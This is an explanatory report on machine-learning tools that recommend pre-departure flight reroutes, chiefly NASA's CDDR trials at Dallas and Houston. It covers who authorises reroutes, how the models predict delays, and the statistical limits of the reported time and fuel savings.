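# Machine-learning tools that recommend rerouting flights before departure: safety risks, trust and evaluation

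## What is a pre-departure reroute, and who decides on it?

A pre-departure reroute is a change that an airline or an air traffic authority makes to a flight's planned route before take-off. Reroutes take departing flights around storms and congestion, often with a longer flight path but a shorter wait on the ground. Rerouting is part of air traffic flow management, which balances the number of flights against the capacity of airports and airspace, hours or minutes ahead.

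Two systems in the United States now support this work with machine learning. NASA, the US space agency, which also researches air traffic, built Collaborative Digital Departure Reroute (CDDR), a service that proposes alternative routes for individual flights, and began testing it in Texas in 2022. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, launched a planning system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) in September 2026, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA had expanded it nationwide by November, according to *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (Broderick, 2026). People still decide whether to follow either system's advice, and a single reroute can need the consent of several of them.

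### One flight, from filed plan to take-off

Some hours before a flight leaves Dallas/Fort Worth for Miami, a dispatcher, the airline employee who plans the flight, picks a route, calculates the fuel needed and files a flight plan with the FAA. The filed route is typically the most direct one.

The dispatcher also shares legal responsibility with the captain for a domestic flight's planning, delay and release under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.533 Responsibility for operational control* (2014), which requires the dispatcher to cancel or replan the flight if either of them thinks it cannot operate safely as planned. Both sign the dispatch release, the document that authorizes the flight, and under the eCFR's *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release* they may do so only if both believe the flight is safe. A late change of route therefore reopens a plan they have already signed,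 because a longer route, for example, needs more fuel.

The dispatcher can change the route by filing a new plan until about 45 minutes before the aircraft pushes back from its parking stand. After that, a lockout prevents the airline from changing the route on its own. But airlines would rather decide just before pushback, because storms move and restrictions come and go. Coupe, Bhadoria and colleagues explain this in *ATD-2 Field Evaluation of Pre-Departure Trajectory Option Set Reroutes*, which describes a forerunner of CDDR that NASA tried around Dallas in 2020 and 2021.

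During the lockout, a reroute needs air traffic control's agreement. In the Dallas trial, the airline submitted one or more alternative routes through a shared screen, and air traffic control approved one. Once the dispatcher and the pilots had agreed to it, air traffic control entered the new route in the FAA's flight data system and cleared the pilots to fly it. Giving that clearance took roughly a minute if the aircraft had a digital data link, because the controller could send the route as a message that loads directly into the flight computer. Otherwise, the controller had to read out every waypoint for the pilots to type in, which could take four or five minutes.

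The pilots can still refuse. In the trial they turned down five of the 112 reroutes that air traffic control had approved.

### Who holds which power

The dispatcher looks after particular flights. The airline's air traffic coordinator works in the same operations centre and deals with the FAA on behalf of the whole airline. The coordinator can request a reroute but cannot grant one.

Several government facilities handle the Miami flight. The tower controls the runways and taxiways and gives the departure clearance. The terminal radar approach control (TRACON) handles climbing and descending traffic in the surrounding airspace, which extends about forty miles around Dallas. Beyond that, Fort Worth Center, an en route centre, takes over and then passes the flight to other centres along the way. The FAA's Command Center watches traffic across the whole country.

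Most controllers in towers, terminal facilities and centres separate aircraft. Traffic managers work alongside them, managing flows of flights from traffic management units at the centres and at designated terminal facilities. The FAA's *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities* divides authority among these units. A terminal unit oversees the balance of traffic between departure fixes, the named points through which departing flights leave the airspace around an airport, and can hold aircraft at their stands when the taxiways fill up. Each unit may adjust flows within its own facility as it sees fit, but the Command Center has the final say on any measure that affects more than one facility. If two terminal facilities disagree, the centre mediates, and the Command Center decides if mediation fails. The New York TRACON is an exception because it has to work with three centres, so it goes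 straight to the Command Center.

Moving departures from one fix to another at the same airport is therefore largely a local matter, but sending traffic into another facility's airspace involves more people and more phone calls.

### Why a storm forty miles away keeps aircraft on the ground

The terminal airspace around Dallas has sixteen departure fixes, four on each side of a rough square, as Youlton, Amblard and Coupe describe in *Quality of Candidate Flights and Submission Prediction in Collaborative Digital Departure Reroute*. Controllers call each group of four a departure gate, which is unrelated to the gates where passengers board. Dallas/Fort Worth shares the fixes with Dallas Love Field, ten miles away, and with several smaller airports, so a rush at one airport can delay flights from another.

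Suppose a thunderstorm sits on the eastern boundary. Traffic managers may close three of the four eastern fixes and send all eastbound departures through the one that remains. They often add a miles-in-trail restriction, a required distance between successive aircraft in the stream. According to the FAA's *Chapter 18. Traffic Management National, Center, and Terminal*, the purpose is to divide traffic into manageable flows and leave room for other aircraft to merge. (Where it can, the FAA now wants its facilities to schedule aircraft by time instead, under the FAA's *Chapter 11. Traffic Management Procedures*.)

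In an invented but realistic example, aircraft cross the fix at 300 knots, or five nautical miles a minute. With a 20-mile restriction, one aircraft can cross every four minutes, or 15 an hour. If 40 flights are due to leave eastward in that hour, 25 are still waiting at the end of it. Circling just short of the fix would waste fuel, so departing aircraft wait on the taxiways and at the parking stands.

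Meanwhile, the northern and southern fixes may have spare capacity. Switching the Miami flight from the eastern route to the southern one would add little distance. In the Dallas trial, Miami was the most common destination among the flights that air traffic control approved for a reroute around a restriction. When one flight leaves the queue, every flight behind it also moves up a slot. In the example above, ten flights behind the Miami departure would save four minutes each.

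Coupe and colleagues found opportunities to reroute flights in calmer conditions too. After a storm passes and the eastern fixes reopen, flights that air traffic control had already moved to the long detour stay on it unless someone changes their plans back. On an ordinary day, an alternative route may start from a runway closer to the aircraft's stand.

### Telephone calls and lists of preferences

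NASA's *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability*, a summary of the project for its future users, says that in bad weather the airline and the FAA negotiate new routes by voice, one flight at a time and under time pressure. They do this "with no shared picture of what's available". The airline knows how much fuel the flight carries and which passengers will miss connections, while the traffic manager knows which fixes are open and how full the airspace beyond them is. Each has to ask the other for this information when both are busiest.

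A Trajectory Option Set (TOS) puts the airline's half of that conversation in writing beforehand. It is a list of the alternative routes that an airline is willing to fly for a given flight. Each route carries a Relative Trajectory Cost (RTC), the minutes of delay that the route must save before the airline will consider it. The FAA's *Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)* (2014), a guide to the national programme for which the FAA introduced the lists, gives an example with seven options for a flight from Denver to Washington Dulles. Five of them show the pattern:

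| RTC (minutes) | Route, roughly | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kansas City and St Louis | None |
| 25 | Kansas City, Indiana, Ohio | None |
| 35 | Nebraska, Iowa, Illinois | None |
| 65 | North through Iowa and Wisconsin | Valid 20:30–22:00 |
| 120 | South through Oklahoma City and Nashville | Valid 20:45–22:45, with 45 minutes' notice |

Storms might delay this flight by 50 minutes on its usual route, by 20 minutes on the Indiana route and not at all on the Iowa-Illinois route. The Indiana route would then save 30 minutes against an RTC of 25, so it just qualifies. The Iowa-Illinois route would save 50 minutes against an RTC of 35, which makes it the better choice. Adding each route's RTC to its delay gives the same ranking, with totals of 50 for the usual route, 45 for Indiana and 35 for Iowa-Illinois. CDDR applies the same test, and a flight becomes a candidate flight when the tool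 predicts that an alternative route would save more than its RTC.

That sum depends on the delay figures, which are predictions. The RTC mostly reflects extra distance and how willing the airline is to fly the route. It does not measure whether the flight can fly the route safely, so the airline has to ensure that when it draws up the list. *Flow Evaluation Team* (Williams and Vital, 2023), a presentation by a joint FAA and airline group, describes a procedure in which the FAA warns of possible storms and each airline replies with routes that the flight has the fuel and the qualifications to fly. These might include low-altitude escape routes or routes over deep water. The traffic manager can then choose one without first calling the airline to check that the aircraft can fly it. In the Dallas trial, airlines and air traffic control agreed to list only Coded Departure Routes, which are standard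 alternatives between two airports that the FAA publishes and that both sides had already vetted.

Evans and Lee (2019), in *Using Machine-Learning to Dynamically Generate Operationally Acceptable Strategic Reroute Options*, reported that few airlines had invested in tools to generate lists of routes beyond the standard ones. The business case was unclear, and the lists could create more work for dispatchers.

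Europe's central counterpart to the Command Center is the Network Manager, run by EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body for air traffic management. *A Machine Learning Approach to Air Traffic Route Choice Modelling* (Marcos, García-Cantú and Herranz, 2018) outlines its three planning phases, which take place a week or more ahead, from six days to one day ahead, and on the day itself. EUROCONTROL's *Flight Efficiency* (2024) describes the Network Manager's automated Group Rerouting Tool, which helps airlines improve their flight plans.

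### Managing flows and separating aircraft

Controllers are responsible for separation, which means keeping aircraft a required minimum distance apart to prevent collisions. The minimum is usually three nautical miles near an airport and five en route. A miles-in-trail restriction also sets a distance between aircraft, such as 20 miles at a departure fix, but its purpose is to keep the next facility from receiving more traffic than it can handle. If a traffic manager sets that spacing badly, flights wait too long or a controller gets too busy. The controller still has to keep the aircraft apart, whichever route they are on.

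Traffic managers change routes because of weather, crowded airspace or an uneven load on the fixes, while controllers change them to keep aircraft apart or because a pilot asks to go around a cloud. The records do not show which of the two made a change. This was a problem for Evans and Lee, who trained a model on past route changes to predict which new routes air traffic control would accept. They wanted only the traffic managers' decisions, so they excluded shortcuts and any change that stayed within one centre's airspace. They acknowledged that this filter could remove some traffic managers' decisions and keep some made by controllers.

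Tools like CDDR and SMART work on traffic flows, and their immediate aim is efficiency. The FAA's *Section 1. Organizational Missions* also puts efficiency at the centre of traffic management, whose purpose is to balance demand with capacity so that the country gets the most out of its airspace. Airlines measure the gains in minutes and fuel. Safety is a separate measure, and a reroute can do well on one and badly on the other. If a reroute leaves the Miami flight waiting twenty minutes longer than necessary, the tool has failed, though nobody is in danger. A reroute that saves twenty minutes would look like a success in the delay statistics even if it took the aircraft towards a storm with little spare fuel.

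### The machine-learning terms

CDDR's predecessor calculated delays using a detailed description of each airport's surface, which engineers had to write and maintain by hand. That took too much effort to repeat across the country, so NASA planned to replace it with machine learning. A learned model is a formula with adjustable numbers, which a computer fits to past examples rather than an expert setting them. These examples, called training data, could be thousands of departures with their stands, runways, weather and actual taxi times. The prediction error is the difference between what the model predicts for a flight and what happens. If it predicts a 15-minute taxi and the aircraft takes 22 minutes, the error is seven minutes.

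A small error on the training data is weak evidence that a formula will work on new cases, because a flexible enough formula can fit chance variation in past data as well as real patterns. Developers therefore set aside other examples, called the test data, and measure the error on those.

Youlton and colleagues developed a score to identify the candidate flights worth an airline's attention, and judged it by whether airlines had requested the reroute. The score combined six facts about each flight, including the predicted delay saving and whether the aircraft had a data link. To find the best weights, they tried 1,771,561 combinations on 536 flights from late April to mid-September 2022. They grouped the flights by score and drew a line relating score to the share of reroutes requested. With the weights they finally chose, the line accounted for 91% of the variation between groups. The same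 line accounted for 22% on 391 later flights, from mid-September 2022 to March 2023.

A search through that many combinations will find some that fit partly by luck. The later flights also came from autumn and winter, when Dallas has fewer of the storms that make reroutes worthwhile. This kind of difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called distribution shift. The later period had only 44 requested reroutes, too few to determine how much of the drop came from luck and how much from the season.

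## How does a learned model arrive at a rerouting recommendation?

CDDR estimates when a flight would take off on its filed route and on each alternative route, and then compares the times. Machine learning supplies some of the inputs, such as the runway and the taxi time. Ordinary rules do the rest, including the final check of whether the predicted saving exceeds the airline's RTC. Coupe, Amblard and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Airport Surface Model*, describe the version that NASA ran around Dallas in 2022:

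| Step | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the data feeds | One consistent record per flight | Rules |
| Predict the airport configuration | Which runways are in use, and in which direction | Learned |
| Predict each flight's runway | Departure or arrival runway | Learned |
| Predict taxi and landing times | Earliest possible take-off; times when arrivals occupy the runway | Learned |
| Schedule all flights | Take-off time on each route | Rules |
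| Compare the saving with the RTC | Candidate flight or not | Rules |
| Request and approve | New route or no change | People |

Other researchers have built models that predict whether traffic managers would accept a route, or whether the FAA is about to order reroutes across a whole region.

### From data feeds to a take-off time

The FAA publishes flight plans, aircraft positions and traffic restrictions through a data network called System Wide Information Management. Airlines add the time they expect each flight to leave its stand. These feeds sometimes contain conflicting data about the same flight, so a program called the Fuser applies hand-written rules about which source to use for each item. Another program works out which restrictions apply to each flight, and also collects local restrictions that appear only on a separate FAA status page.

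The learned models then run in a fixed order, because most of them need another model's output. The first model predicts the airport configuration. *A Recursive Multi-step Machine Learning Approach for Airport Configuration Prediction* (Khater, Rebollo and Coupe) describes this model, which uses the weather, the expected numbers of arrivals and departures, and the current configuration. It predicts one time step at a time and uses each prediction as an input to the next, which keeps the forecast stable.

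The configuration is an input to the runway models, and the runway is an input to the models for taxi time and landing time. All of these models use XGBoost, a program that builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no questions about the input.

The taxi model predicts how long the aircraft would take to reach the runway if nothing were in its way. Adding this to the airline's expected pushback time gives the earliest possible take-off time. The prediction is hard to check because most aircraft meet other traffic. Coupe and colleagues had no true values for comparison, so they used the output of NASA's older model. At Dallas/Fort Worth, the learned model predicted taxi times that were 1.48 minutes longer on average, and the team could not tell which model was more accurate.

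The scheduler, which has no learned parts, then works out how long each flight has to wait. It treats the predicted landing times as fixed and fits departures into the remaining runway time. It also spaces departures at each fix according to the restrictions in force. The runway and fix limits affect one another, so the scheduler goes through the fixes and airports repeatedly until the times stop changing. For example, when one flight waits for a slot at the eastern fix, another can take its place on the runway and reach its own fix earlier.

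Next, the scheduler redoes the calculation for each alternative route, assuming that only that flight switches. The process repeats every 10 seconds, according to Coupe's slides on the system, or every 30 seconds, according to the paper. A flight can therefore become a candidate and stop being one within minutes.

CDDR calculates each flight's saving as if only that flight were moved, so the savings for several flights cannot be added together. If an airline moved five flights to the southern fix at once, each would probably save less than CDDR predicted.

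### What the learned models replaced

NASA's older system already had a scheduler that took its inputs from the hand-built airport model. Engineers had drawn each airport's stands, taxiways and runways as a network of points and links. They had also written controllers' working knowledge, such as which runway serves which departure fix, into decision trees. To predict a take-off, the program looked up the runway for the flight's fix, found the shortest path to it and simulated the aircraft moving along that path at a speed taken from past data.

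This worked well at Dallas but took too much work to extend to many airports. The learned models extract the same patterns from records of past flights, so NASA can retrain them for another airport. In a 2025 study included in NASA's *Digital Information Platform Technical Papers*, the team ran the learned models on live traffic around Houston.

The change also had costs. The old model tracked each aircraft across the airport and updated its prediction every 30 seconds. The learned one updates only once, when the aircraft leaves the parking area and enters the taxiways. The old system also let controllers enter their plan for which runway would serve which fix, whereas the learned model has to infer that plan from past behaviour. (It still came within about one percentage point of the old system's accuracy on departure runways.)

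A learned model also needs live data in the same form as its training data. If engineers clean the historical records one way and the live feed another, the predictions get worse. To prevent this, the team stores each model in a single file with the code that prepares its inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose the Miami flight from the previous section could take off at 15:00 if there were no queue. The scheduler estimates a delay of 25 minutes on the filed eastern route and 8 minutes on the southern alternative, which gives take-off times of 15:25 and 15:08. The predicted saving of 17 minutes exceeds the RTC of 12 minutes that the airline has given the southern route, so the flight becomes a candidate and appears on the airline's screen.

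The flight saves those 17 minutes at the runway. If the southern route takes nine minutes longer to fly, the flight will reach Miami only eight minutes earlier. Youlton and colleagues explain that CDDR also estimates the saving on arrival and the total saving for the airline's later flights.

The predicted saving is the difference between two uncertain times. Suppose its error follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 minutes. About two-thirds of errors would then be smaller than 10 minutes. The true saving falls below the RTC only if the prediction is more than five minutes too high, and five minutes is half a standard deviation. The chance that the reroute really saves more than 12 minutes is therefore:

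P(saving > 12) = Φ((17 − 12) / 10) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 69%

Here Φ(0.5) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point half a standard deviation above its mean. In about three cases out of ten, the airline would accept a detour that did not meet its threshold. The chance that the reroute saves no time at the runway is about 4.5%.

The size of the error matters as much as the predicted saving. The 69% chance rises to 84% if the error's standard deviation is 5 minutes and falls to 60% if it is 20 minutes. A flight with a predicted saving of 13 minutes would also be a candidate, but its chance of beating the RTC would be only 54% with the original standard deviation of 10 minutes.

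CDDR calculates a probability of this kind for each candidate but uses only the predicted saving to decide which candidates to list. The probability seems informative. When Youlton and colleagues trained a model to predict which reroutes airlines would request, the probability was the most useful of the six inputs, ahead of the predicted saving.

The ten-minute figure is invented but plausible. For American Airlines flights at Dallas/Fort Worth in the summer of 2022, take-off times predicted at pushback had errors with a standard deviation of 6.3 minutes. If the errors on two routes were unrelated, the error in the saving would have a standard deviation of 6.3 × √2, or about 8.9 minutes. The errors are probably related, since a late pushback delays the flight on either route, and shared errors cancel out, which would make the error in the saving smaller. But airlines often have to decide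 before pushback, when more can still change. Nobody can measure the error in the saving directly, because each flight takes off on only one of the routes.

### How a wrong runway leads to a wrong recommendation

Suppose CDDR predicts that the Miami flight would use a runway close to its stand if it took the southern route, but the tower would actually use one on the far side of the airport. The taxi model takes the predicted runway as an input, so its estimate is six minutes too short. The scheduler also puts the flight in the wrong queue, and the wait in the correct one is three minutes longer.

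On the southern route the flight would therefore take off at 15:17 instead of 15:08. The real saving is eight minutes, which is below the RTC of 12, so the flight should not have been a candidate. CDDR would still show a saving of 17 minutes, with no indication that this figure depended on the runway.

Conversely, if CDDR underestimates the delay on the filed route, it may hide a reroute that was worth taking. The airline would never see that reroute, so probably nobody would notice the mistake. Wrong predictions for other flights also matter, because they change the length of the queue.

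NASA built two safeguards into the runway model. If an essential input is missing, the model returns a default answer. If a prediction is obviously wrong, such as a southbound take-off when the airport's broadcast reports northbound traffic, the software replaces it. Neither safeguard catches a plausible but wrong runway prediction.

The team's monitoring software also checks whether wrong inputs led to a wrong prediction. In one snapshot from Dallas/Fort Worth, the runway model was right for 58 of the 66 flights whose inputs were all correct (88%) and for 22 of the 27 with at least one wrong input, such as the wrong departure fix (81%). Wrong inputs should make the predictions worse, but with so few flights the difference could easily be chance.

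### From candidate to request

Airlines turn down most candidates, requesting only 107 of the 927 that Youlton and colleagues analysed. The median request came about 20 minutes before pushback, well inside the lockout.

Airlines can have good reasons to decline a recommendation. CDDR does not account for weather further along the route, so it may recommend the southern fix when a storm lies across the flight's path an hour beyond that fix. The dispatcher has to check for that weather separately.

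Youlton and colleagues also tried to predict which candidates airlines would request. Their best model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each built with some randomness so that the trees differ. It was right for 88% of the later flights. A model that always predicted "no request" would have been right for 89%, because airlines had declined 347 of those 391 reroutes.

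The recorded outcomes that such a model learns to predict, called labels, have another weakness. A missing request does not show that the reroute was bad, because the dispatcher may not have had time to look at it.

### Predicting which routes traffic managers will accept

CDDR chooses among routes that the airline has already listed. Evans and Lee wanted to generate the list automatically, keeping only the routes that air traffic control would probably accept in the current weather and traffic.

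Their method starts from the routes that flights filed or received between April and June 2015. For a given pair of airports, it groups routes that lie close together and picks one well-used route from each group. A random forest of 100 trees then estimates the probability that traffic managers would accept each chosen route. The forest uses 52 inputs, including the extra flying time, how often past flights used the route, forecast storms, and how busy each sector along the way would be. A sector is a block of airspace that controllers manage as a unit.

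Evans and Lee tested the method on a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Newark on 12 July 2015, when storms lay across the usual path. It found 73 routes, which fell into 47 groups. The highest score, 0.85, went to a route just north of the blocked area that closely matched the reroute the flight received. The shortest routes, which ran through the forecast storms, scored 0.6, and the longest detours scored 0.4 or less. The score reflects how closely a route resembles traffic managers' past choices, so it cannot replace a check that the aircraft can fly the route safely.

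In 2019 Evans and Lee reported an accuracy of 0.96 on examples held back from training. That figure depends heavily on how they labelled the data. They used 3,443 real route changes from July to September 2015 as examples of acceptable routes. But the FAA does not record the reroutes that traffic managers reject, so Evans and Lee had no real examples of unacceptable routes.

Evans and Lee created 5,913 artificial examples instead. For each real change in July, they found up to five other routes the flight could have taken and labelled them unacceptable because nobody had used them. Some of these routes may have been good, since a traffic manager who picks one of four workable routes has not rejected the other three. Evans and Lee acknowledged that their model therefore doesn't separate whether a route is acceptable from whether a traffic manager would prefer it to the alternatives.

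Most of the 52 inputs also added little, as the accuracy was still 0.95 with only the top four. Those four measure how much the new route changes the flying time, the number of sectors crossed and the load on those sectors. Evans and Lee suggested that a simple rule using the same factors might be enough. Their data are now more than a decade old, so the accuracy may not hold for today's traffic.

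### Predicting when the FAA will order reroutes

In bad weather the FAA's Command Center holds a planning call every two hours and publishes the results as advisories. A reroute advisory lists pairs of airports or regions and the routes that flights between them must use. An airline that could predict an advisory could prepare its own alternatives before the FAA assigned a route.

*Reroute Prediction Service* (Romani de Oliveira, Ayhan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Boeing built to predict reroute advisories up to a few days ahead. It uses forecasts from the US government's global weather model. The team kept four of the more than 600 quantities in the forecast because they were clearly correlated with past advisories. These included the moisture in the air and the energy available to thunderstorms.

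Boeing built two versions. One predicts whether an advisory will affect a particular en route centre, using only the weather inside that centre's airspace. The other predicts whether the FAA will issue a particular advisory by name, using the weather across the whole country. Predicting an advisory by name is possible because traffic managers draw on a book of standard plans, so the same advisories recur with small changes. For both versions, the team tested several types of model and kept the one that performed best.

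The team reported average accuracy above 90%, but this figure is hard to interpret because advisories are rare. Only 16% of days in the two years of data had one, and an advisory typically lasts a couple of hours. On the original data, a model that always predicted "no advisory" would be right on 84% of days.

The team balanced the data by creating artificial examples that blended the weather from real advisory periods. They describe doing this before separating the training data from the test data. If so, some test examples were blends of cases in the training data, and the reported accuracy is probably too high. For their own detection score, they counted an advisory as covered if the predicted period overlapped with it at all.

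The system has no information about how many flights airlines have scheduled, even though the same storm might require an advisory on the Friday before a holiday and none on a quiet Saturday. *A Predictive Services Architecture for Efficient Airspace Operations* (Romani de Oliveira, Ayhan and colleagues, 2025) still listed flight schedules and confidence intervals for the predictions as future work.

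### What the labels leave out

| Design | What it predicts | When | What the training or test data lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDDR | Minutes saved at take-off on another route | Mostly in the last hour before pushback | The delay on the route the flight did not take |
| Evans and Lee | Whether traffic managers would accept a route | Before departure or in flight | Reroutes that traffic managers rejected |
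| Boeing | Whether the FAA will issue a reroute advisory | Up to a few days ahead | Whether the advisory was necessary, and which flights it affected |

Evans and Lee's model and Boeing's model learn to imitate decisions, including poor ones. If traffic managers avoided a workable route out of habit, Evans and Lee's model would give that route a low score. If the FAA tended to issue advisories too early, Boeing's model could predict them accurately without helping anyone decide whether they were needed.

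CDDR's learned parts mostly predict events that someone can check afterwards, such as which runway a flight used or when it landed. Its digital requests could also supply some of the data that Evans and Lee lacked, because when an airline asks for a specific route and air traffic control refuses, the system can record a real rejection with the traffic and weather at that moment.

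## What have trials with real traffic shown?

NASA has run CDDR or its predecessor on live traffic since 2020, first around Dallas and then around Houston. In each place, NASA started in shadow mode, where the software runs on live data but nobody acts on its output, and then moved to live use.

| Period | Place | Source of the predictions | Use | Reroutes in the savings analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
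| 2020 | Dallas | Hand-built model | Shadow mode | None |
| November 2020 to September 2021 | Dallas | Hand-built model | Live | 86 |
| April to September 2022 | Dallas | Both models, in parallel | Accuracy comparison | None |
| January 2022 to May 2024 | Dallas | Learned models | Live | 108 |
| About a year, to August 2024 | Houston | Learned models | Shadow mode | None |
| Fiscal year 2025 | Houston | Learned models | Live | Not stated |

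### The first reroutes at Dallas

Throughout 2020, NASA recorded what the tool would have recommended for each flight as it pushed back. The team used these records to identify three situations in which a reroute could help: restrictions at a departure fix, recovery after a storm, and ordinary days. The records could not show whether airlines and controllers would act on the recommendations.

Live use ran from 22 November 2020 to 17 September 2021, with the FAA, American Airlines, Southwest Airlines and the regional carrier Envoy. Coupe and colleagues counted 216,391 departures by these airlines that had an alternative route available. Of these, 1,569 (0.7%) were candidates for rerouting when they pushed back. The airlines requested reroutes for 307, and air traffic control approved 112.

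Approval seems to have depended on how much work the reroute made for controllers. A third of the requested flights had a digital data link, but more than half of the approved ones did, which implies approval rates of roughly 60% with the link and 25% without it. Daily approvals also followed daily requests less closely during restrictions and storm recovery (correlations of 0.42 and 0.53) than on ordinary days (0.71). The team attributed this to controllers being too busy in bad weather to analyse every request.

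Savings differed widely between the three situations:

| Situation | Minutes saved at take-off | Minutes saved on arrival | Predicted minutes saved across all flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction at a fix | 13.9 | 9.8 | 30.0 |
| Recovery after a storm | 4.7 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| No restriction | 4.9 | 4.9 | 11.9 |

The arrival saving after storms is large because those reroutes replaced a long detour. On days without restrictions, most approved reroutes went to Colorado Springs. Coupe and colleagues suggested that the airline could plan for this regular opportunity in its schedule.

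Across the 86 flights analysed, the average saving at take-off was 8.1 minutes, against a prediction of 9.6. NASA, the airlines and the FAA had agreed which of the 112 approved flights to leave out. They reasonably omitted the five whose pilots refused the new route, but they also dropped two because the airport changed its direction of operation after the approval, and seven as "general outliers". A change of direction is one way a prediction can go wrong, and some of the outliers may also have been bad predictions. If the seven outliers had each lost 20 minutes, including them would cut the average saving to 6.0 minutes.

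### Learned and older predictions in parallel

The first live trial used the hand-built airport model, so its savings say nothing about machine learning. Between 29 April and 16 September 2022, NASA ran the learned models and the older system on the same traffic. Coupe and colleagues compared them on about 255,000 departures and arrivals at Dallas/Fort Worth and 82,000 at Love Field:

| Prediction | What the older system used | Older system | Learned models |
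|---|---|---|---|
| Departure runway, Dallas/Fort Worth | The controllers' own runway plan | 94.2% correct | 93.2% correct |
| Arrival runway, Dallas/Fort Worth | The FAA's arrival scheduler | 56.4% correct | 63.0% correct |
| Landing time, Dallas/Fort Worth | The arrival scheduler or, failing that, the FAA's national flow system | 66.1% within 2 minutes | 78.9% within 2 minutes |
| Take-off time, Dallas/Fort Worth | The hand-built model | 62.5% within 5 minutes | 63.7% within 5 minutes |
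| Take-off time, Love Field | The hand-built model | 57.9% within 5 minutes | 73.8% within 5 minutes |

The take-off figures cover only American's flights at Dallas/Fort Worth and Southwest's at Love Field, because those airlines supplied expected pushback times. Love Field had only one runway open for most of the period, so the team did not compare runway predictions there.

For departure runways, the learned model's result is good because the older system had the controllers' own plan, which made it hard to beat. For arrival runways, the learned model did better than the FAA's scheduler but still got the runway wrong for more than a third of flights, and those errors carry over into the departure schedule.

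Much of the improvement in timing came from removing a constant error. Aircraft landed 1.29 minutes later on average than the older system predicted and 0.29 minutes later than the learned model predicted. The standard deviation of the error hardly changed, falling from 1.87 minutes to 1.74. Adding one minute to each of the older system's predictions would probably have closed most of the gap. The gain at Love Field was similar. Flights there took off 3.6 minutes earlier on average than the older system predicted and 2.0 minutes earlier than the learned models predicted, and the spread of the errors was about the same.

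The take-off comparison also used predictions made at pushback, which are probably more accurate than those that airlines have when they decide.

### Reroutes with the learned models

In 2022 NASA announced that CDDR had saved more than 24,000 pounds of fuel at Dallas/Fort Worth since January, and that its engineers had found the learned predictions "slightly better" than the earlier ones. In *Towards Sustainable Aviation with Efficient Airspace Operations*, Coupe and Saxena analysed 108 reroutes between 1 January 2022 and 4 May 2024, about four a month. The average predicted saving at take-off was 12.8 minutes, and the average "actual" saving was 8.7 minutes. They called this a slight reduction, although the difference is about a third of the predicted saving.

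CDDR's estimated total fuel saving was 83,893 pounds, or roughly 12,500 gallons. NASA credited an earlier tool at Charlotte with saving more than a million gallons between 2017 and 2021. That tool managed when departures left their stands, so it could affect far more flights than CDDR, which needs an alternative route and several people's consent for each reroute.

### The delay on the route not flown

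To know how much time a reroute saved, NASA would need to know when the same flight would have taken off on its original route. Nobody can observe that, so NASA uses the prediction in its place:

Predicted saving = predicted taxi time on the filed route − predicted taxi time on the alternative

"Actual" saving = predicted taxi time on the filed route − real taxi time on the alternative

Taxi time here includes any wait in the queue. Suppose the Miami flight from the earlier example pushes back at 14:45. CDDR predicts a taxi time of 40 minutes on the filed eastern route and 23 minutes on the southern one, a saving of 17 minutes. The flight takes the southern route and taxis for 27 minutes, so NASA would record an actual saving of 13 minutes (40 minus 27). But if the eastern queue had cleared sooner than expected, the flight might have needed only 30 minutes on its filed route. The reroute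 would then have saved three minutes, but NASA would still have recorded 13.

The predicted taxi time on the filed route appears in both formulas. Subtracting one from the other therefore removes it:

Predicted saving − "actual" saving = real taxi time on the alternative − predicted taxi time on the alternative

Coupe and Saxena plotted predicted against actual savings for each flight and found it encouraging that the points followed the diagonal. Both savings figures use the same prediction for the filed route, so comparing them tests only the prediction for the alternative route. The points would tend to line up even if the filed-route prediction were poor.

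The estimated saving of 8.7 minutes may be too high. In the parallel run, American's flights at Dallas/Fort Worth took off an average of 1.69 minutes earlier than the learned system predicted. If the filed-route predictions for rerouted flights had the same bias, about 1.7 of the 8.7 minutes would not be real savings.

NASA's records could help settle this. Most candidate flights kept their filed routes, so their actual taxi times are known and could be compared with the predictions. Neither Coupe and Saxena nor the report on the first live trial makes that comparison. It would be imperfect, because airlines may have declined the candidates that looked doubtful, but it would test the half of the calculation that the published results do not test.

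The other savings rest on more assumptions. For the arrival saving, NASA calculates the extra flying time from the difference in distance and the planned speed, not from the actual arrival time. The saving across all flights is entirely a prediction. It averaged 29.8 minutes per reroute, with 12.8 minutes for the rerouted flight and 17 minutes for the flights around it.

The fuel total includes those predicted savings for other flights. For the rerouted flight, the team estimated fuel use on the ground from its engine type, and fuel use in the air from tables the airlines provided. For every other flight, they assumed a Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in the area. The 83,893 pounds is therefore an estimate, not a measurement of fuel burned.

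### Why the best-looking route tends to disappoint

CDDR looks for the alternative with the largest predicted advantage, so its prediction for the route it picks tends to be too optimistic, even if the predictions for each route are right on average. Suppose a flight has four alternative routes, none of which would save any time, and the four predicted savings have independent, normally distributed errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The highest of the four predictions will be 1.03 standard deviations above zero on average, so the route the tool picks will appear to save about 10 minutes. With two alternatives the figure is 5.6 minutes, and with ten it is 15.4.

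The RTC gives only partial protection. If all four routes have an RTC of 12 minutes, each worthless route has an 11.5% chance of passing the test, so the chance that at least one of the four passes is 1 − 0.885⁴, or about 39%. Flights that become candidates this way would show an average saving of about 17 minutes.

In practice, the errors in the four predicted savings are not independent, because all four use the same prediction for the filed route. If error in that prediction accounts for half of the variance of each saving's error, the best of the four would appear to save about 7 minutes instead of 10. But CDDR also selects among flights. In the first live trial, 0.7% of eligible flights became candidates, and these would have included a disproportionate number whose filed route was predicted to be slower than it was, or whose alternative was predicted to be faster.

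The results from Dallas fit this pattern. The 108 rerouted flights took 4.1 minutes longer to reach take-off than CDDR had predicted for their new routes, while American's flights as a whole took off slightly earlier than predicted. If the prediction errors had a standard deviation of about 6.3 minutes, as in the parallel run, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 1.2 minutes in a sample of 108. Selection may not fully explain the gap, because entering a new route can itself delay a flight.

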